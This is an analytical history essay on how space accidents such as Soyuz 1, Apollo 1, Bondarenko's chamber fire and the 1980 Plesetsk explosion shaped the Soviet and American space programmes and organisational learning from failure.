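Parachute problems delayed the return to crewed flights. By late September 1967, nearly half of 20 landing-system tests had gone wrong in some way. Utkin's investigators cleared Soyuz for uncrewed flights that autumn but barred crews until the parachutes were safe. The delay was partly forced and partly a matter of restraint, since the same organisations had launched Komarov after three failures.

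They also became more careful with Gagarin. Five days after the crash, Kamanin told him he had practically no chance of going into space again. Gagarin died in March 1968 when his training aircraft crashed.

The crew transfer planned for Komarov's mission took place in January 1969, 21 months late, when Yevgeny Khrunov and Alexei Yeliseyev crawled from one Soyuz to another. Both men had been waiting to join Komarov in April 1967.

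### The flight around the Moon

Siddiqi's statement that the crash "immediately stopped all three major Soviet piloted space projects" is true of crewed flights, but it is easy to exaggerate the crash's effect on the circumlunar flight planned for the November anniversary.

Six days after Komarov died, Mishin drew up a new schedule that still met the anniversary, with four uncrewed L1 flights between June and August followed by three with crews. The first L1 was to fly with the old parachute system because the engineers had no time to fit a better one. The crash was an absorbed accident by the definition used earlier for the R-16 and Apollo 1. Valery Bykovsky, who would have commanded Soyuz 2, told journalists in Hungary in February 1968 that Komarov's death had "a certain retarding effect" but had caused no essential changes to the programme. He was speaking as an official representative,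 but the schedules support his account.

Other problems prevented the anniversary flight. The first fully equipped L1 spent four months in testing and was not ready until July 1967. It took off on 28 September, but its Proton rocket crashed because somebody had left a rubber plug in a first-stage engine. Ustinov estimated that the failure cost 100 million roubles and caused a delay of two or three months. The next Proton failed in November. Even if Komarov had landed safely, a crew could not plausibly have flown around the Moon that month.

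The crash delayed the docking mission so much that the L1 managers gave up a plan to launch the crew in a Soyuz and transfer them to the L1 in Earth orbit. The crew would instead launch on the Proton, which was still unproven, so the managers added two uncrewed flights. In January 1968 an L1 parachute collapsed in a test and the capsule exploded on the ground. This and more failures that winter helped postpone the next launch until March.

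Most of the trouble that followed came from elsewhere.

| Date | Mission | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1967 | Uncrewed L1 | A rubber plug blocks the propellant supply to an engine, and the rocket crashes |
| 22 November 1967 | Uncrewed L1 | An engine in the second stage fails to ignite |
| 2 March 1968 | Zond 4, flown out to the Moon's distance | A dirty star sensor prevents a guided return, and controllers blow up the capsule |
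| 22 April 1968 | Uncrewed L1 | A short circuit in the spacecraft shuts down the rocket |
| 15 July 1968 | Uncrewed L1, on the pad | An upper-stage tank bursts during a test |
| September 1968 | Zond 5, around the Moon | Guidance fails on the return, and the capsule lands in the Indian Ocean |
| November 1968 | Zond 6, around the Moon | The cabin loses its air, and the capsule crashes after dropping its parachute too early |

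Controllers destroyed Zond 4 over the Gulf of Guinea because they feared the Americans would recover it. Its descent would have subjected a crew to up to 20 times the force of gravity, but they would probably have survived.

The accident of 15 July 1968 is much less famous than the Soyuz 1 crash but may have set the Soviet Union back more in the race around the Moon. A faulty cable sent a wrong command, an oxidiser tank burst in the rocket's upper stage, and a Captain Khridin died. The spacecraft tipped over against the tower, with tonnes of fuel and explosives above more than 150 technicians. Mishin's team took two weeks to dismantle it and had to give up the July and August launch dates.

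Before this, the managers had planned to send a crew around the Moon in November or December 1968. Afterwards, many of the engineers thought January 1969 was more realistic. Apollo 8 reached the Moon in December 1968. With two more months, the engineers might have found the faults of Zond 5 and 6 sooner and corrected them in time, but the repairs would still have had to work at the first attempt.

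The authorities had also become more cautious by the time they cancelled the crewed flight planned for early December 1968. In April 1967 they had launched Komarov in a spacecraft that had never completed a successful test. The Soyuz 1 crash is a plausible reason for the change. Another is Zond 6, which flew less than a month before the planned flight and would have killed a crew. If the memory of Komarov's death did tip the decision, the resulting caution set the Soviet Union back more than the repairs after the crash did.

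### The N-1, and why the Soviet Union lost

The Soyuz 1 crash probably had almost no effect on the race to land on the Moon, because the landing had to wait for the N-1 rocket anyway. The N-1 first flew in February 1969. By then cosmonauts had been flying in Soyuz again for four months and had completed the crew transfer that Komarov's mission was meant to rehearse.

The N-1 had 30 engines in its first stage. On the first launch, a fire broke out and the control system shut down all the engines after about 70 seconds. On the second, on 3 July 1969, an engine exploded just after lift-off and the rocket fell back onto its pad. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon 17 days later. Even a perfect N-1 flight would not have let the Soviet Union land a crew first, because the rocket was still in uncrewed tests. The Soviet government hid the explosion from the public until 1989.

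An earlier start would have helped the Soviet Union in the Moon race only if the builders had also used the time to test the N-1 rocket properly. The late start is the simplest explanation for the Soviet defeat, since the leadership approved a landing more than three years after Kennedy's speech. But the N-1 failed on all four launches, the last in November 1972. If the programme had begun three years sooner and gone just as badly, the fourth failure would have come in November 1969, four months after Apollo 11. The builders had skipped ground tests of the complete first stage, partly for lack of money.

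Splitting effort among many projects made the shortage worse. Besides its separate circumlunar and landing projects, the Soviet Union was working on an orbital spaceplane and two other military crewed spacecraft. Siddiqi counts six Soviet crewed programmes in 1967 and only two in the much richer United States, Apollo and an Air Force space station. The Soviet military projects competed with the N-1 for money, factories and political attention, though they did not all use the same engineers.

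The effect of Korolev's death in January 1966 is harder to judge. He had more authority than Mishin and might have won more money or forced the rival bureaus to cooperate. But he had never fully managed either, and the decision to skip the N-1's ground tests dates from his time. He was not noticeably more careful with crews either. Alexei Leonov survived the first spacewalk in 1965, but Korolev had sent him without a fully successful test flight beforehand.

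## Did either side slow down because of the other's accident?

There is no good evidence that either country slowed its Moon programme because the other had lost a crew. Each stopped flying people for a year and a half or more after its own accident in 1967. Each sent condolences after the other's accident, and the Soviet Union also adopted some new fire-safety standards. Both sides responded much more strongly to each other's progress.

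### How Moscow saw the Apollo 1 fire

The Soviet Union publicly expressed sympathy after the fire. According to NASA, Radio Moscow said that people there were "deeply grieved" and that the astronauts' courage had won their esteem. The Soviet embassy in Washington also issued a longer comment by Yuri Marinin, a science commentator for a Soviet press agency. In *Where Is the Danger Hidden?*, Marinin (1967) described space travellers as representatives of all mankind and wished the replacement crew a safe flight.

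Marinin thought the fire had set back the plan to land before 1970. If pure oxygen was to blame, NASA would have to stop using it, and the redesign would take several years. Otherwise, NASA could repair the fault and might not need to change the spacecraft's design. He also said the mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in Soviet cabins was safer.

NASA took a course between the two, giving up pure oxygen only on the launch pad. A Soviet planner reading Marinin in February 1967 could not have known whether the Americans had lost years or hardly any time.

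On 9 March General Kamanin gave an interview to Warsaw Radio. According to Siddiqi's history for NASA, Kamanin promised new crewed flights that spring, but said that no date was fixed and that cosmonauts would fly only when success was assured. He implied that unnecessary haste had killed the three Americans and that the Soviet programme was free of it.

Kamanin's own diary makes this hard to believe. In extracts in PBS's *Space Race Diary*, he wrote on 4 January 1967 that the country's leaders were demanding a flight around the Moon in the anniversary year as a "spectacular success". In December 1968 he wrote that haste had killed Komarov.

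The extracts don't include his reaction to the fire, but an entry from three weeks later suggests the fire had not made the Soviet military more generous about safety. The Air Force wanted a search and rescue service for returning cosmonauts. Andrei Grechko, the acting defence minister, replied, "I won't give you personnel, I won't give you any money." He added that he was against Moon missions in general.

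The engineers took the fire as a warning, though a narrow one. In *Rockets and People*, Chertok (2011) recalls that fire specialists explained the danger of pure oxygen to his colleagues. Soviet spacecraft did not have the same fault, but the bureau began studies for Soyuz and the lunar landing craft that led to standards for fire-safe materials and designs. Chertok doesn't suggest that this work delayed a flight.

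The Apollo 1 fire probably wasn't the reason Soyuz 1 flew so early, though some Soviet officials may have seen it as a chance to get ahead. Managers had chosen March 1967 for the crewed mission before the fire, and in The Space Review, Siddiqi does not include the fire among the reasons he gives for the premature launch. The managers wanted to answer the ten Gemini flights, which had ended before the fire.

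If anything, the fire should have made it easier for the Soviet managers to wait. The Americans could not fly a crew for many months, so the Soviet Union could have made another uncrewed Soyuz test without falling further behind in crewed flights. The managers launched Komarov anyway, with May Day and the November anniversary still approaching.

### What made Soviet engineers hurry

In January 1968, no American had been in space for 14 months. Yet Sergei Afanasyev, the minister responsible for the Soviet space industry, told Mishin's bureau that it faced the American space programme as a rabbit faces a boa constrictor.

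Mishin's first deputy, Sergei Okhapkin, called Chertok and other senior colleagues together to discuss what to do. He said they were also under smaller pressures from their own projects: Soyuz, the circumlunar spacecraft, the landing project and a military missile. The men spent an evening comparing the work with the deadlines and proved to one another that they could not meet them. Chertok remembers that they stayed optimistic, and suspects that having so many important assignments helped.

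He writes that American achievements motivated them "far more effectively" than constant pressure from their superiors. He mentions the ten Gemini flights and the announced plans for a docking test and a crewed flight around the Moon in late 1968. But he describes Komarov's death as a plea to spare no effort in testing, and when Air Force officers argued about future crews, he told them to wait until Soyuz worked reliably without people.

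Even the troubled flight of Apollo 6 in April 1968 did not make the Americans look weak to Chertok and his colleagues. From around that time, he recalls descriptions and photographs of the control centre in Houston, which had a computer screen for every controller. His own colleagues, who sat on creaky chairs in front of a wall of charts and reached for telephones, joked that they were in the Stone Age.

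Chertok wrote decades later and may have remembered the Americans' successes better than their troubles, but Kamanin's diary from the time has the same emphasis. When Apollo 7 took off on 11 October 1968, ending the long American pause, he noted that the Americans had announced the date months earlier and kept to it exactly.

### What Washington made of Soyuz 1

Komarov died while Congress was still holding hearings on the Apollo 1 fire. The fire had already grounded NASA's astronauts, so the agency could not respond to his death by postponing its next crewed flight, and any American restraint is hard to detect. But the fire is enough to explain the main decisions about Apollo's pace, including those to redesign the spacecraft and keep the deadline.

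Soyuz 1 also gave the Americans no clear reason to speed up or slow down. A congressman could have concluded that the Soviet Union was in trouble and NASA could slow down, or just as easily that a country willing to fly an unready spacecraft would soon try something bolder. NASA's engineers could learn little from the accident because the Soviet government gave a false account of how the parachute had failed.

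Webb went on warning Congress about the Soviet Union after Komarov's death, saying that it was building a rocket even larger than the Saturn V. Sceptics nicknamed the rocket "Webb's Giant", but it was real and was called the N-1.

Congress cut NASA's budget request that summer from about $5.1 billion to about $4.6 billion, at a time when the Vietnam War was putting heavy pressure on the federal budget. The cuts fell mainly on projects planned for after the first landings, and Congress kept funding the race itself. The cuts therefore don't show that the United States eased off because of the Soviet accident.

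### Apollo 8 goes to the Moon

In the summer of 1968, NASA planned to test the command module and the lunar lander together in Earth orbit that December, on the first Saturn V launch with people aboard. But the lander had reached Cape Kennedy in June with many faults, and by early August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, realized it would not be ready until 1969. He proposed sending the command module to the Moon without it.

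| Date in 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 August | Low puts the idea to his superior in Houston, and managers of the spacecraft, rocket and launch site discuss it in Alabama the same day |
| Mid-August | Colleagues reach Webb at a United Nations conference in Vienna, and he reluctantly allows preparations |
| 19 August | NASA announces that Apollo 8 will fly without a lander, but not that it may go to the Moon |
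| September | Zond 5 flies around the Moon without a crew and returns to Earth |
| 7 October | Webb leaves NASA, and his deputy, Thomas Paine, takes over as acting administrator |
| 11 to 22 October | Apollo 7 tests the command module in Earth orbit with a crew |
| 10 November | The Soviet Union launches Zond 6 towards the Moon |
| 11 and 12 November | Paine approves a flight into lunar orbit, and NASA announces it |
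| 21 December | Apollo 8 takes off |

Webb would not commit NASA to a lunar flight until Apollo 7 had flown. He had spent the spring of 1967 defending the agency before Congress and had good reason to fear what would happen if another crew died. The engineers who had spent the same period rebuilding the spacecraft were more willing to go. The fire may therefore have made Webb more cautious while giving Low a command module he trusted.

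The risks of Apollo 8 were considerable. The Saturn V had flown only twice, and engineers had tested their fixes for the Apollo 6 failures only on the ground. Nobody had left Earth orbit before. Once the spacecraft was circling the Moon, the crew needed its one large engine to fire to get home, and without a lander they had no backup engine. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon in April 1970, the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would almost certainly have killed the crew because they had no lander.

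### Did the Soviet threat send it there?

PBS's *The Soviet Lunar Program & the Space Race* states that reports of Soviet technology spurred NASA to change the mission. It quotes the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov, who said that Low "had very good information" and feared that the Soviet Union would get there first. Apollo 8's commander, Frank Borman, later recalled that Deke Slayton, who oversaw the astronauts, had told him the CIA expected a Soviet flight around the Moon before the end of the year.

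American intelligence agencies took the possibility of a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon seriously. In April 1968 they judged that it was unlikely before the second half of that year and more likely in 1969.

American analysts had been watching for a Soviet lunar landing programme for years. Dwayne Day and Asif Siddiqi, in Spaceflight (2003), describe an April 1961 estimate that gave 1966 as the earliest date for a Soviet crew to fly around the Moon and about 1969 for a landing. The Soviet Union had no lunar landing programme at that time, but the analysts assumed that it would want one.

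NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, met CIA officials in November 1962 to discuss what evidence to look for. He gave them a NASA document warning that the Soviet Union might be able to run its tests without clear signs of a lunar programme until shortly before the landing. In April 1963 the head of the board that approved the CIA's main estimates still had no evidence of a landing programme, but he put the chance of Soviet competition at better than even. Satellites soon photographed the construction of an enormous launch site. Spaceflight concludes that the CIA got some technical details of the Soviet programme wrong but was surprisingly accurate about its schedule.

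Even so, the engineering reason was probably the stronger one. Low made his proposal more than a month before Zond 5 flew, when he already knew that the Saturn V and the command module would be ready in December but the lander would not. Waiting for the lander would delay NASA by two or three months, and flying the command module alone in Earth orbit would mostly repeat Apollo 7. A trip to the Moon would let NASA test the navigation, communications and high-speed return to Earth it needed for a landing.

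Apollo 8's flight path also suggests that NASA wanted more than to beat the Soviets to a flight around the Moon. For that, the crew could have looped around the Moon once and come back, which was safer because they would not have depended on an engine to leave lunar orbit. NASA instead had them orbit the Moon ten times, which taught it more about how to land there.

But the threat may have helped persuade Low's superiors to accept the risk. If everyone had been sure that no cosmonaut would fly around the Moon before 1970, Webb and Paine could have waited for the lander more comfortably, though they would still have had Kennedy's deadline to meet. After Zond 5, no one could rule out such a flight. Most likely, the late lander prompted the plan and the Soviet flights made it easier to approve.

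Leonov's other claim, that the Soviet Union could have sent cosmonauts around the Moon six months before Apollo 8, is much less credible. He blamed the delay on the caution of the chief designer, Mishin. But in June 1968, six months before Apollo 8, no Soviet spacecraft of this type had flown around the Moon even without a crew. Leonov had been training for the lunar programme and lost his own chance to go, and he may have remembered the spacecraft as readier than it was.

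On 10 November, in the extracts that PBS published, Kamanin wrote that the Soviet Union was "far better prepared" for a crewed flight to the Moon but could not leave it to chance. He thought the Americans were willing to face great risks. Zond 6 took off that day and crashed a week later, which showed that the Soviet Union was less ready than he had thought and that his caution was justified.

When Apollo 8 left for the Moon, Kamanin wrote that Komarov's death had created "a tendency of hedging". According to PBS, Jim Lovell, who flew on Apollo 8, later discussed the race with former cosmonauts and also thought the Soviet leaders had been too cautious.

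Both countries had lost people in 1967, but only the Soviet Union held back in December 1968. The difference probably had more to do with the latest tests than with those deaths. Apollo 7 had just carried a crew in orbit for 11 successful days, while the uncrewed Zond 6 flight would have killed anyone aboard.

### An explosion the Americans discovered too late

The N-1 that fell back onto its launch pad on 3 July 1969 harmed the Soviet landing project far more than Soyuz 1 had. It could not have affected the pace of Apollo 11, because American photo analysts apparently did not see the damage to the pad until after Apollo 11 had landed.

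An American reconnaissance satellite passed over the launch site on 3 August, but its film then had to return to Earth and be developed at a laboratory in New York State. In mid-August, about three weeks after Neil Armstrong returned from the Moon, a CIA photo interpreter named Jack Rooney looked at the area through his microscope and shouted "Jesus Christ!", according to Spaceflight. The metal grilles over the flame trenches were gone, one of the lightning towers was down, and scorch marks surrounded a hole in the pad.

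Both countries soon lost much of their interest in the Moon. NASA cancelled three of its planned landings in 1970, mostly to save money, and flew the last one in December 1972. Kamanin wrote in January 1970 that top Soviet officials' interest in space had "diminished drastically" since the "debacle" of the Moon race. Winning the race slowed the Americans more than any Soviet accident had, and by Kamanin's account losing it had a similar effect on the Soviets.

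### Condolences and a rescue treaty

The accidents of 1967 did lead some people to call for cooperation. After Komarov died, Webb asked publicly whether the lives already lost could have been saved if the two countries had known each other's plans and worked together fully. The Soviet government did not take up the suggestion, and it refused to let American astronauts attend Komarov's funeral.

The Rescue Agreement, a treaty on helping astronauts, opened for signature on 22 April 1968, almost exactly a year after the Soyuz 1 crash, and came into force that December. The timing suggests a link to the deaths but does not prove one. The treaty requires countries to report astronauts in distress, rescue those who come down on their territory and return them promptly. They must also help with rescues at sea if they can.

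But diplomats at the United Nations had been discussing help for astronauts since the early 1960s, before the accidents. The Outer Space Treaty, which called astronauts "envoys of mankind" and already required countries to assist them, opened for signature on 27 January 1967, the day of the Apollo 1 fire. The deaths may have helped diplomats settle the details more quickly, since the General Assembly approved the text of the Rescue Agreement that December.

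The agreement also required very little of the competitors, who did not have to share designs, explain accidents or slow down. It would not have helped the Apollo 1 crew, who died on their own country's launch pad, or Komarov, who crashed inside the Soviet Union. It did not reflect much trust either, since only a month before the signing Soviet controllers had destroyed Zond 4 to keep the Americans from getting it.

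### Soyuz 11 and the joint flight

Relations were very different by the time of the next Soviet deaths in space. In October 1970 engineers from both countries met in Moscow to discuss a system that would let American and Soviet spacecraft dock. One argument for it was that either country could rescue the other's crew. Apollo 13 had made that argument more vivid six months earlier, and the Soviet government had offered help with the recovery. But NASA had begun proposing closer cooperation before Apollo 13 flew.

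On 30 June 1971, days after another round of talks in Houston, three cosmonauts died on their way home in Soyuz 11. Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev had spent more than three weeks in space, most of it aboard Salyut 1, the first space station. When the sections of their spacecraft separated, a valve opened that should have stayed shut until the capsule was close to the ground. The air escaped, and the men were not wearing spacesuits.

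This time the Soviet government allowed an American astronaut, Thomas Stafford, to help carry the coffins at the funeral. The deaths were at least as shocking as Komarov's, so the accident itself can't explain why Moscow was more welcoming than it had been four years earlier. By then the Moon race was over, the two governments were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, and their engineers were already meeting regularly.

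The deaths did not slow the American programme. Apollo 15 left for the Moon on 26 July, less than four weeks later. NASA urgently wanted to know the cause, because it was planning long flights aboard its own space station, Skylab. If weeks of weightlessness had killed the cosmonauts, Skylab's crews might be in danger too. In July a Soviet commission announced that the cabin had lost pressure, which largely removed that fear. The Soviet Union did not fly another crew until September 1973, after reducing the crew from three to two and giving them pressure suits.

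President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed in May 1972 that an Apollo and a Soyuz would dock in orbit in 1975. This gave NASA a much stronger reason to ask about Soviet failures, because its astronauts would board a Soyuz. During the preparations, Soviet engineers gave their American colleagues a fuller explanation of the faulty valve and what they had changed.

The Soviets were also fairly quick to report a new failure. On 5 April 1975, a little over three months before the joint flight, a Soyuz rocket failed on the way up and its two cosmonauts made an emergency landing in the mountains of southern Siberia. Soviet officials told NASA within days and explained that the rocket was an older model than the one for the joint mission. Senator William Proxmire, who had long doubted the safety of Soviet spacecraft, wanted the joint flight postponed. NASA accepted the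 explanation, and the two spacecraft docked on schedule on 17 July.

The easing of the Cold War, known as détente, explains this openness better than the accidents do. In 1967, when the Soviet Union was still competing for the Moon, it did not share its engineering findings even after two fatal accidents within three months. In the 1970s it shared some of them with a partner that could otherwise have refused to fly. The deaths gave both sides a good reason to build compatible docking equipment, but the governments did so only once they also had political reasons to cooperate.

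## Did secrecy keep rocket builders from learning?

Almost six years before the Apollo 1 fire, a Soviet cosmonaut burned to death in a training chamber full of oxygen-rich air. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1986. If hiding an accident ever led to deaths in the rival country, this is the most likely case.

### The death of Valentin Bondarenko

Valentin Bondarenko was 24, the youngest of the first twenty Soviet cosmonaut trainees. In March 1961 he spent ten days in an isolation chamber at a medical institute in Moscow. Scientific American's *Apollo 1* describes 16-inch walls that absorbed every sound, and doctors who communicated with the man inside using lights. No trainee knew beforehand how long he would stay. The air was kept at reduced pressure and enriched with oxygen to imitate a spacecraft. It contained 50 per cent oxygen according to Siddiqi, or 60 per cent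 according to another account, compared with 21 per cent in ordinary air.

On 23 March Bondarenko took off his medical sensors, wiped his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool, and threw it away without looking. It landed on a hot plate. He tried to put out the flames himself, and his woollen suit caught fire. The doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the hatch because the pressure inside differed from that outside. Bondarenko died eight hours later, twenty days before Gagarin flew.

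Officials suppressed the news to protect morale, and Siddiqi could not find out when they told the other trainees. At least one trainee may have known immediately. A surgeon who treated the dying man and later emigrated remembered a young officer waiting by the hospital telephone. The surgeon later saw the officer in the newspapers and recognised him as Gagarin.

The story came out slowly. Oberg (1988) recounts in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* that a cosmonaut's 1977 book described a "young Valentin" without hinting that he was dead. In 1982 an émigré magazine mentioned a rumour about a fire in a pressure chamber but got the victim's name wrong. The surgeon's account, published in 1984, also got the name wrong. The newspaper Izvestiya printed his real name in April 1986.

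By 1973 Oberg had collected about a dozen other stories of dead cosmonauts, most of them about deaths on secret space flights, and concluded that all the flight stories were baseless. An American engineer who had heard in the 1960s about a cosmonaut burned on the ground would have had little reason to believe that story over the others.

### Could the news have saved the Apollo 1 crew?

Oberg thinks secrecy might have kept rocket builders from learning. In both fires the cabin contained material that burned fiercely in oxygen, nobody could open the hatch quickly, and there was no effective firefighting equipment. He suggests that knowing a cosmonaut had died this way could have been enough to prevent the American deaths.

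The timing supports his argument. Alan Shepard was about to become the first American in space, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA would have found it hard to ignore news that a cosmonaut had died in a fire six weeks before Shepard's flight, and that news would have come years before anyone built an Apollo cabin.

But American engineers already had plenty of evidence that oxygen was dangerous, and they got more every year. *The Apollo 1 Fire*, by the physician Campbell (2017), and Apollo Explorer describe some of the warnings and fires.

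| Year | Warning or fire |
|---|---|
| 1958 | A paper on Manhigh, an Air Force balloon programme, explains the choice of a cabin with 60 per cent oxygen after tests showed how readily materials burned in pure oxygen |
| 1962 | Two men testing a Gemini spacesuit narrowly escape a fire in a pure-oxygen chamber at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas |
| 1964 | A Navy study recommends a limit of 40 per cent oxygen |
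| 1964 | Emmanuel Roth, in a survey written for NASA, warns that even supposedly flame-proof materials would burn in the Apollo cabin |
| 1964 | Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, writes that the fire hazard of pure oxygen is "especially great on the launching pad" |
| 1964 to 1966 | Three oxygen fires break out, one each year, at the AiResearch facility in California |
| 1965 | Oxygen fires break out at Brooks and at a Navy diving unit in Washington |

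Neither warning was secret. Roth wrote his for the agency that would fly the spacecraft. Hendel, who worked for the company building it, named the place where the fire would later happen.

Some of the American fires also resembled the Apollo fire more closely than Bondarenko's did. The air in his chamber was about half oxygen, at reduced pressure. Campbell counts three fires in uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support equipment during the two years before the Apollo fire, probably the ones at AiResearch. At least one broke out in pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, the pressure NASA planned to use in space.

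The Americans lacked research on pure oxygen above normal air pressure, which NASA used to fill the cabin on the launch pad. Campbell found no published studies of it. An honest Soviet report on Bondarenko would not have provided that research.

### Why NASA did not act on what it knew

Pure oxygen at low pressure kept the spacecraft light and simple and reduced leaks. A 1961 paper on Mercury acknowledged the fire hazard, and its remedy was to keep the pressure as low as possible. This was reasonable in orbit but did not help on the launch pad, where technicians raised the pressure to check for leaks.

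NASA then had two fires of its own while testing this kind of atmosphere in chambers with people inside. A 1963 paper explained them away by pointing out that "any habitable atmosphere will support combustion". That is true but leaves out how fast things burn. A crew might have time to smother a small fire in ordinary air, but the Apollo 1 crew had only seconds.

Years without a disaster probably had more influence than any of these papers. In 1967 Floyd Thompson, who had led the investigation of the fire, told the U.S. Senate that pure oxygen had a long record of reliable operation in flight and that nobody had yet solved the problems of working with two gases. Frank Borman, the astronaut on the review board, also told the Senate that "we overlooked the potential hazard" of combining combustible material, pure oxygen and something to ignite them.

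The astronauts had not worried enough about fire on the ground either. They recommended 45 improvements to the early Apollo spacecraft, including a new hatch, and North American acted on 39 of them. The hatch was planned for later. According to Apollo Explorer, the astronauts wanted it mainly to make it easier to get out for spacewalks and at the end of a flight.

After the fire, NASA quickly found out what it needed to know. It set up a flammability board in September 1967 and had completed 38 tests by 7 January 1968, according to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*. A second series that month tested the 60 per cent oxygen mixture that NASA would use on the pad. That was well above the limit in the Navy study, but the test cabin had far less in it to burn. NASA could have run similar tests in 1964 without any help from Moscow.

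Disclosing Bondarenko's death in 1961 would therefore probably not have saved the Apollo 1 crew, though a cosmonaut's death would have been harder to dismiss than a fire in an uncrewed test. NASA explained away fires in its own chambers, and it could have explained away Bondarenko's even more easily and banned only hot plates in response. He had thrown an alcohol-soaked swab onto a hot plate, and as his rescuers pulled him out he kept repeating that the fire was his own fault.

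Even the fatal Apollo 1 fire, the most famous oxygen fire, did not immediately make everyone more cautious. Four days later, two Air Force technicians died in a fire in another pure-oxygen chamber.

Secrecy did keep Bondarenko's death out of the evidence, and the effect may have outlasted the secrecy. *Hyperbaric and hypobaric chamber fires* (1997), a review of chamber accidents, counts only two deaths in low-pressure chambers from 1923 to 1996. Those appear to be the two Air Force technicians, which would mean the review omits Bondarenko, although Izvestiya had printed his name eleven years earlier.

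### What Soviet engineers learned from Soviet accidents

Soviet spacecraft builders seem to have learned more about fire from Apollo 1 than from the death of their own trainee, Bondarenko. Chertok's bureau began its fire-safety studies only after the American accident, six years after Bondarenko died.

Secrecy is one possible reason for the delay. Another is that Bondarenko died in a medical institute's chamber, and the designers may not have seen how his death was relevant to a spacecraft with a cabin atmosphere closer to ordinary air. Either way, they could read the American review board's published report, but there was nothing comparable on Bondarenko's death.

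The silo fire at Baikonur on 24 October 1963, three years to the day after the R-16 explosion, is weaker evidence about secrecy. www1.ru's *The Day Rockets Don't Fly* (2025) reports that the fire broke out during work with a training version of the R-9A, the liquid-oxygen missile from Korolev's bureau, and killed eight people, though other accounts give seven.

Secrecy about the earlier disaster probably did not cause these people's deaths. The government had hidden it from the outside world, but people at Baikonur had seen the flashes and buried the dead. The detailed findings about the R-16 would not have helped much, since they concerned the control system of a different missile. The general advice to take better safety measures would have been more useful, but crews did not need a secret file to understand it. By custom, Russia no longer launches anything from Baikonur on 24 October,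 according to The Space Review.

### The wrong explanation at Plesetsk

The best evidence that Soviet habits prevented learning comes from Plesetsk, a launch site in northern Russia. On 18 March 1980 a crew there was fuelling a Vostok-2M, a descendant of the R-7, to launch a military satellite. The rocket exploded at 7:01 p.m., a little over two hours before the planned launch. Forty-four people died in the fire and four more in hospital.

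A government commission under Leonid Smirnov blamed the crew, concluding that an unauthorised action by one of them had caused material soaked in liquid oxygen to catch fire. Many of the crew were dead and could not respond, and the commission was under political pressure to protect the factory that had built the rocket. A crew mistake also seemed more likely than a hardware fault because this model had flown for 16 years with only one failure in flight.

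The verdict let the programme move on quickly. On 4 June, 78 days after the explosion, another Vostok-2M took off from the neighbouring pad and put the same type of satellite into orbit.

On 23 July 1981, another crew narrowly avoided the same kind of accident. This time investigators found a likely cause in the filters for the hydrogen peroxide that drove the rocket's fuel pumps. Hydrogen peroxide breaks down into steam and oxygen, releasing a lot of heat, and some metals greatly speed up this reaction. The filters contained a lead solder that could make the peroxide explode on contact.

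The filters explain the explosion better than the commission's account does. They account for two events instead of one, and the Plesetsk rocket exploded just after the crew finished loading the peroxide. More than 80 per cent of surviving eyewitnesses also placed the first explosion in the rocket's upper stage. But nobody could confirm which type of filter the destroyed rocket carried. When an official committee withdrew the charge against the crew in 1999, it said only that the filters were "probably" to blame.

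The technical correction therefore took 16 months and the official correction 19 years. If the filters were at fault, crews spent those 16 months fuelling rockets that might have had the same defect.

Secrecy from the public did not directly cause this, since the investigators had the wreckage and the witnesses from the start. But secrecy did prevent anyone outside the system from questioning the verdict. Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported the launch as a success, and the government did not admit the explosion until 1989. The survivors and the families of the dead had good reason to challenge the commission, and if they had been able to speak to newspapers or a parliament, it would have found it harder to blame the crew and end its inquiry there.

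### How much do launch organisations learn from failure?

These cases are memorable because people failed to learn, so they cannot show how often organisations do learn. Management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tried to measure this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They concluded that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn more from failures than from successes, and forget the lessons of failure more slowly.

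strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarises the study. Madsen and Desai used records of more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about one in eleven, had failed. They used a logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating how the odds of an outcome change with other factors, to relate each launch's chance of failure to the organisation's earlier record. Organisations that had already had a failure were less likely to fail than those with none on record. Past successes brought no similar gain.

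They also estimated that, after a year, an organisation still had 89 per cent of what it had learned from a failure but only 34 per cent of what it had learned from a success. At those rates, about 70 per cent of the lessons from failure and 4 per cent of the lessons from success would be left after three years.

This would fit NASA's experience with oxygen, because Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn poorly from small failures and near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only minimally. A similar foam loss the next year destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and NASA investigated exhaustively. In the Apollo programme, the chamber fires before 1967 were similar early warnings that NASA learned little from.

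Madsen and Desai also argue that organisations are less likely to improve when they scapegoat the people involved, as the first Plesetsk commission did.

The study is less informative about secrecy, because its main figures concern what organisations learn from their own failures, while secrecy mostly affects what they can learn from other people's. Records of orbital launches also miss many of the accidents that governments hid. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) calls spaceflight an arena where failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", which is fair for rockets that fail in flight. But none of the R-16, Apollo 1 and Plesetsk accidents was a failed orbital launch, since the R-16 was a missile, Apollo 1 burned during a rehearsal, and the Plesetsk rocket exploded before anyone tried to launch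 it.

### A problem with the statistics

There is a more basic reason to be careful with these results. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual way of measuring such learning can find it where there is none. The usual model, in its simplest form, is:

*chance of failure = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far)*

If *c* is negative, each failure seems to make the next one less likely, and researchers take this as evidence of learning.

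A company whose launches fail purely at random would still appear to learn from its failures because of how the launches are grouped. Each group contains the launches with the same number of earlier failures, so the first group runs up to and including the first failure, the second runs to the second failure, and so on. In every completed group, the only failure comes last, when the company has its highest number of successes for that group. In the model, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. Since the true risk never rises, this has to be balanced by failures appearing to make it less likely.

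In one simulation of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure and no learning, the model estimated that every failure cut the risk by about 3 percentage points, three times the actual risk. Running totals also make chance results appear significant far too often in standard tests, because past events never drop out of the totals.

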